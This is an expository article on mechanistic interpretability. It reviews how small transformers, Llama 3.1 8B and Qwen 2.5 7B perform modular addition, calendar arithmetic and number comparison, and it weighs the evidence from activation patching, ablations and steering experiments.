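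## Calendar arithmetic and number comparison: a shape the network does not use

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models compute with the shapes that researchers find in their activations. In one, Llama 3.1 8B represented the months in a circle but answered calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. In the other, Qwen 2.5 7B represented numbers on a curve but compared them mainly along straight lines. Researchers had already seen a simpler version of this problem in small networks, where two different algorithms seemed to work on the same circle.

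### Two algorithms on one circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a limit, as hours do on a clock. The networks added numbers from 0 to 58, and many networks arranged these numbers in circles. A 12-hour dial, with 30 degrees per hour, is enough to show the two ways of adding 10 and 3.

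In the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the angles. 300 plus 90 degrees is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. For 6 + 7, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees, but doubling that angle gives 390 degrees, so the answer is the same.

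The algorithms differ in how confident they are. On a circle where neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the logit of a possible answer c is

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, while the Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre, so the Pizza can't produce an answer from this circle alone. Two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another, so networks use several circles with different spacings.

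Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weighted every position equally.

| Measurement | Equal attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to either input vector has the same effect on the logits. The effect should be the same in the Pizza, which begins by averaging the two vectors. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's logit depends mainly on the difference between a and b. Both measurements suggested that the first network used the Pizza and the second used the Clock.

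When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the first network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. The two formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would explain about 81 percent even in a perfect Pizza network, so the 75 percent doesn't mean that the network was partly a Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the two kinds of network were more alike than they had seemed. They re-examined the original networks and trained 703 of each type. In both original networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts. The Clock predicts a circle, because all pairs with the same sum should share one point on the edge. The two types still differ, because some neurons in the standard transformers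 also respond directly to the sum. Gradient symmetricity also differed strongly between the types on average, although it could not classify every network correctly.

Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one general method, in which each circle narrows down the possible answers and the network picks the answer they have in common, but they accept that networks can carry out this method in different ways. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues, in the original account of the Pizza, confirmed the doubling of the angle by listing a component's outputs for every input, without explaining how the component produced them.

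### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model's representations of the months form a circle at the token that names the month, so the model might rotate six places around it, from August to February. Or it might convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

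Both hypotheses predict the right answer, and they also make the same predictions about ordinary patches between month questions. If a researcher patches the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should change to December whether the model rotates or adds. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) for such patches at the last token. Just before the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 18, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 93 percent for the starting month and 98 percent for the number of months to add. Just after it, the starting month's IIA was about 80 points lower, and patching the answer worked 85 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the MLP in layer 18 combines the two inputs, but it doesn't show how the MLP combines them.

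Other tests can separate the hypotheses. "Two months after January" and "seven months after August" are both March, so they should reach the same point on a circle of months. If the network instead adds the month numbers, the first gives 3 and the second gives 15.

| Test | Rotation | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions that pass December | No harder than other questions | Need an extra step | Harder |
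| Look for a circle of answers at layer 18 | Present | Not required | Not found |
| Patch the two March questions into a plain sum | Same effect | The model answers 3 and 15 | Different numbers |
| Patch 6 + 8 into a month question | No particular month | February | Usually the predicted month |

The first result is the weakest. Llama answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same year. For questions that passed December but added no more than 12 months, the reported accuracies imply a success rate of 67 percent. These questions also add more months on average, which could itself make them harder.

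For the second test, the researchers looked for a circle with the kind of circular probe that had found the weekday ring. At the token naming the month, they found one in every layer. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although they could already patch the answer at layer 18. The probe searched only the five directions along which the activations vary most, so it could have missed a smaller circle. Running the same probe inside the eight-dimensional subspace that DAS found for the answer would be a stricter check.

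### Patching between months and sums

The patches between tasks are the most convincing part of the study. Feucht and colleagues combined the subspaces that DAS had found for the answers to month questions and to plain sums, then replaced the part of the layer 18 activation that lies in the combined subspace. When they patched from a month question into a plain sum, Llama gave the predicted number more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high (such as 114 instead of 14), and it never named a month.

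Llama often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", but patching these failures into a plain sum produced the right number (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. If it had found the month by rotation, it would not have computed 30 at any step.

The reverse patch makes it less likely that Llama computes a sum but gets the month in some other way, a possibility the earlier results leave open. When the researchers patched from 6 + 8 into a month question, the later layers turned 14 into February. This kind of patch gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model answered such questions correctly without a patch. By chance, a patch would give the predicted month about 8 percent of the time.

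Weekdays fit less well. Patching gave consistent results only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, while steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10 and the following Friday is 16. The weekday steering set only the last digit of the sum, and the last digits of 10 to 16 are 0 to 6, so Saturday would count as 0. But a last digit of 5 could then mean either Monday (5) or Thursday (15), so this doesn't fully explain how the model distinguishes the days.

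### Twenty-eight neurons

The sums have a circular geometry, but the circles represent numbers rather than months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like those of the number helix. When they applied these probes to month, weekday and hour questions at layer 18, they found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods determine only the last digit of a sum. They can't distinguish 4 (April) from 14 (February), so the model also needs information about the tens.

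Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write to the subspace for plain sums. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of that MLP's neurons. These form groups that each respond to one of the six periods. The same search on the calendar tasks found almost no others. The table shows the model's accuracy after changes to these neurons, for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | All other neurons in the MLP set to zero | The 28 neurons set to zero | Signs of the 28 neurons reversed |
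|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

These results are strong evidence that the tasks share a mechanism, because the researchers chose the neurons using plain sums and the same neurons also mattered for months. But Llama still answered 37 percent of month questions correctly without them, compared with 8 percent for guessing, so it must have some other way of answering those questions.

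The steering results are weaker. Feucht and colleagues set the waves at layer 18 to the values for a chosen sum, for example changing 7 to 6 so that "four months after March" would give June instead of July. To get a clear effect, they had to make the waves ten times as strong as in the original activation. Even then, results varied between prompts, and steering largely failed on "three months after January". They suggest that these features may not fully override the rest of the computation. A tenfold increase also takes the activation far outside its normal range, whereas the patches between tasks insert values the network produced itself.

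The study is good evidence that Llama does not combine its inputs by rotating around the month circle, but it doesn't show that the circle has no use. Editing the weekday circle at the day token changes the model's answers, as earlier work found, so the model may read the starting month or day from such a circle before converting it to a number, though any arrangement of 12 distinguishable points would be enough for that. Feucht and colleagues also did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and a circle of answers appears in the layers after the addition. They tested only one model and questions about moving forward in time.

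Patching can locate an operation without identifying the shape the model uses to perform it. *Context Is King* (2026) found in experiments on Gemma and Qwen that the prompt can determine how a model arranges a set of concepts, even days of the week. Its patches located the operation that the prompt defined, but the paper notes that they did not show that the model used the arrangement to perform it.

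### Which number is larger?

Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. In the main experiments, both numbers had two digits, and the model answered correctly for every possible pair of different numbers. At layer 13 the numbers lie on a curve, but the researchers found a single direction along which the coordinate rises steadily with the number, roughly as its logarithm.

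Suppose the original prompt contains 12 and 61, and the researcher copies only the coordinate along this direction from a prompt whose first number is 99. Qwen then answers 12, as predicted. This patch makes the model treat the first number as the larger, but the model still writes the number that appears in the prompt. If the patch had transferred the number itself, the answer would have been 99, and if it had done nothing, 61.

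Hindupur and colleagues propose that the model compares the numbers in these steps:

1. It represents the size of each number along a direction at that number's last digit.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second number, along a new direction.
3. The two sizes now lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so together they give a position in a plane.
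4. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP each respond to, or compare, numbers within a limited range.
5. Six neurons in the next layer's MLP combine these results across the whole range.
6. A single direction then records which number is larger, and the model copies that number from the prompt.

The table shows the IIA for patches at different steps. A patch counts as successful if the first digit of the answer is the predicted one.

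| What the patch replaces | Patch changes the first number | Patch changes the second number |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at that number, layer 13 | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| Whole activation at that number, layer 13 | 7.2% | 98.0% |
| Plane containing both sizes, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| One direction for the result, layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

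The plane is the best evidence for the algorithm, because patching its two dimensions works almost as well as patching all 3,584 dimensions of the layer 14 activation. The direction for the second number is also convincing. The researchers found it as the direction of greatest variation, without using the model's answers, and replacing the whole activation there also changes the comparison.

The direction for the first number is more doubtful, despite its higher score. Replacing the whole activation moves it just as far along that direction, yet this patch almost always fails, so the rest of the replacement must cancel most of the effect. The researchers found the direction with DAS, and one of the warning signs in the GPT-2 study of dormant routes was a direction that works when the whole activation doesn't. The whole-activation patch may have failed only because Qwen reads each digit as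 a separate token and the patch left the number's first digit unchanged, although the successful patch along one direction left it unchanged too. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can find shortcuts, and cite the attention head and neurons as independent support.

Replacing a whole activation can also mix up the digits. When the researchers patched from 89 into 52 as the second number, Qwen answered 59, combining the first digit in the prompt with the last digit from the patch. When the whole answer had to match, the success rate for the whole layer 13 activation at the second number fell from 98 to 11.5 percent, while the rate for the single direction hardly changed, at 78.5 percent. The direction therefore seems to separate a number's size from the digits the model needs to copy.

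### Three numbers

Hindupur and colleagues found that when Qwen compares three numbers, it computes whether each one is the largest so far. The last number to get a "yes" is the correct answer. For 40, 70 and 55, the result is "yes" at 70 and "no" at 55, so the answer is 70. If neither the second nor the third number gets a "yes", the first is the largest.

At the third number, the model represents the sizes of all three numbers along separate directions and adds these representations together. Neurons again compare numbers within limited ranges, and a single direction records whether the third number is the largest so far. An attention head in layer 20 then attends to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model finds the most recent number marked "yes" for being the largest so far, but they have not shown how the head does this.

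The evidence is weaker than for two numbers because the patches rarely changed the answer. The researchers instead measured how far a patch moved the logits towards the number in the patched position. By this measure, changing the second number had little effect at the position of the third. This fits the idea that the model had already compared the first two numbers, but it also means the three directions don't play equal roles.

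### Is the curvature unused?

A successful patch along one direction shows that changing the number's position along it is enough to alter the comparison, but not that the model ignores the rest of the curve. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient, since the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

The numbers in the patching experiments were also far apart. When the researchers replaced the largest number with a smaller one, the old and new values both differed from the unchanged number by more than 10. Suppose the model estimates a number's size from the straight direction but uses the curve to correct the estimate by up to 3. A patch that makes 12 look like 99 would make it look larger than 61 with or without the correction. The curve would matter only for close pairs, such as 54 and 57.

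A better test would remove one part of the geometry at a time and measure accuracy on close pairs:

1. Keep each number's position along the straight direction, and replace its coordinates in the other directions of the curve with their averages.
2. Keep the curved coordinates, and replace the position along the straight direction with its average.

If accuracy stayed the same after the first change but fell sharply after the second, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't need the curvature for comparison. If accuracy stayed the same after both changes, the model could use either kind of information. The researcher would have to make the changes at both digits of each number, because otherwise the model could recover the missing information from the unchanged digit.

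Even a clear result would apply only to comparison. A model could use the straight part of the number helix to decide which number is larger, since that requires only their order, and still use the circles for addition, which requires exact values. Claude's line-breaking task needs a more exact comparison, and the curve does seem to help there.

### Finding a case where the rivals disagree

Both 2026 studies used patches to distinguish between rival hypotheses. Researchers can search for such a patch by writing each hypothesis as a series of steps and looking for two inputs that reach the same state under one hypothesis but different states under the other, such as "two months after January" and "seven months after August."

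The researcher then has to find a setting where the difference affects the output. A plain sum works because the model has to write the number itself, whereas in a month question 3 and 15 both become March. In the small networks, a researcher can compare 6 + 7 with 10 + 3. Both have the same answer on a 12-hour dial, but the Pizza's logits show less confidence for the second.

Hindupur and colleagues created a state that no prompt produces, with the size of 99 and the digits of 12. Their hypothesis clearly predicts the answer 12. To get a prediction from the rival hypothesis, that the model uses the curve, a researcher would need to specify an algorithm for comparing curved representations, such as rotating one curve to line up with another, and then calculate how it would treat a point moved off the curve. If that algorithm also gave 12, the patch would not distinguish the two hypotheses.

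Llama may have memorised some answers about months instead of computing them by rotation or addition, since phrases such as "the month after January" are probably common in its training text. Memorisation could explain some of the 37 percent of answers that stayed correct without the 28 neurons. If it does, those answers should mostly be to questions about the next month or two, and patching those questions into a plain sum should reveal the right number less often.
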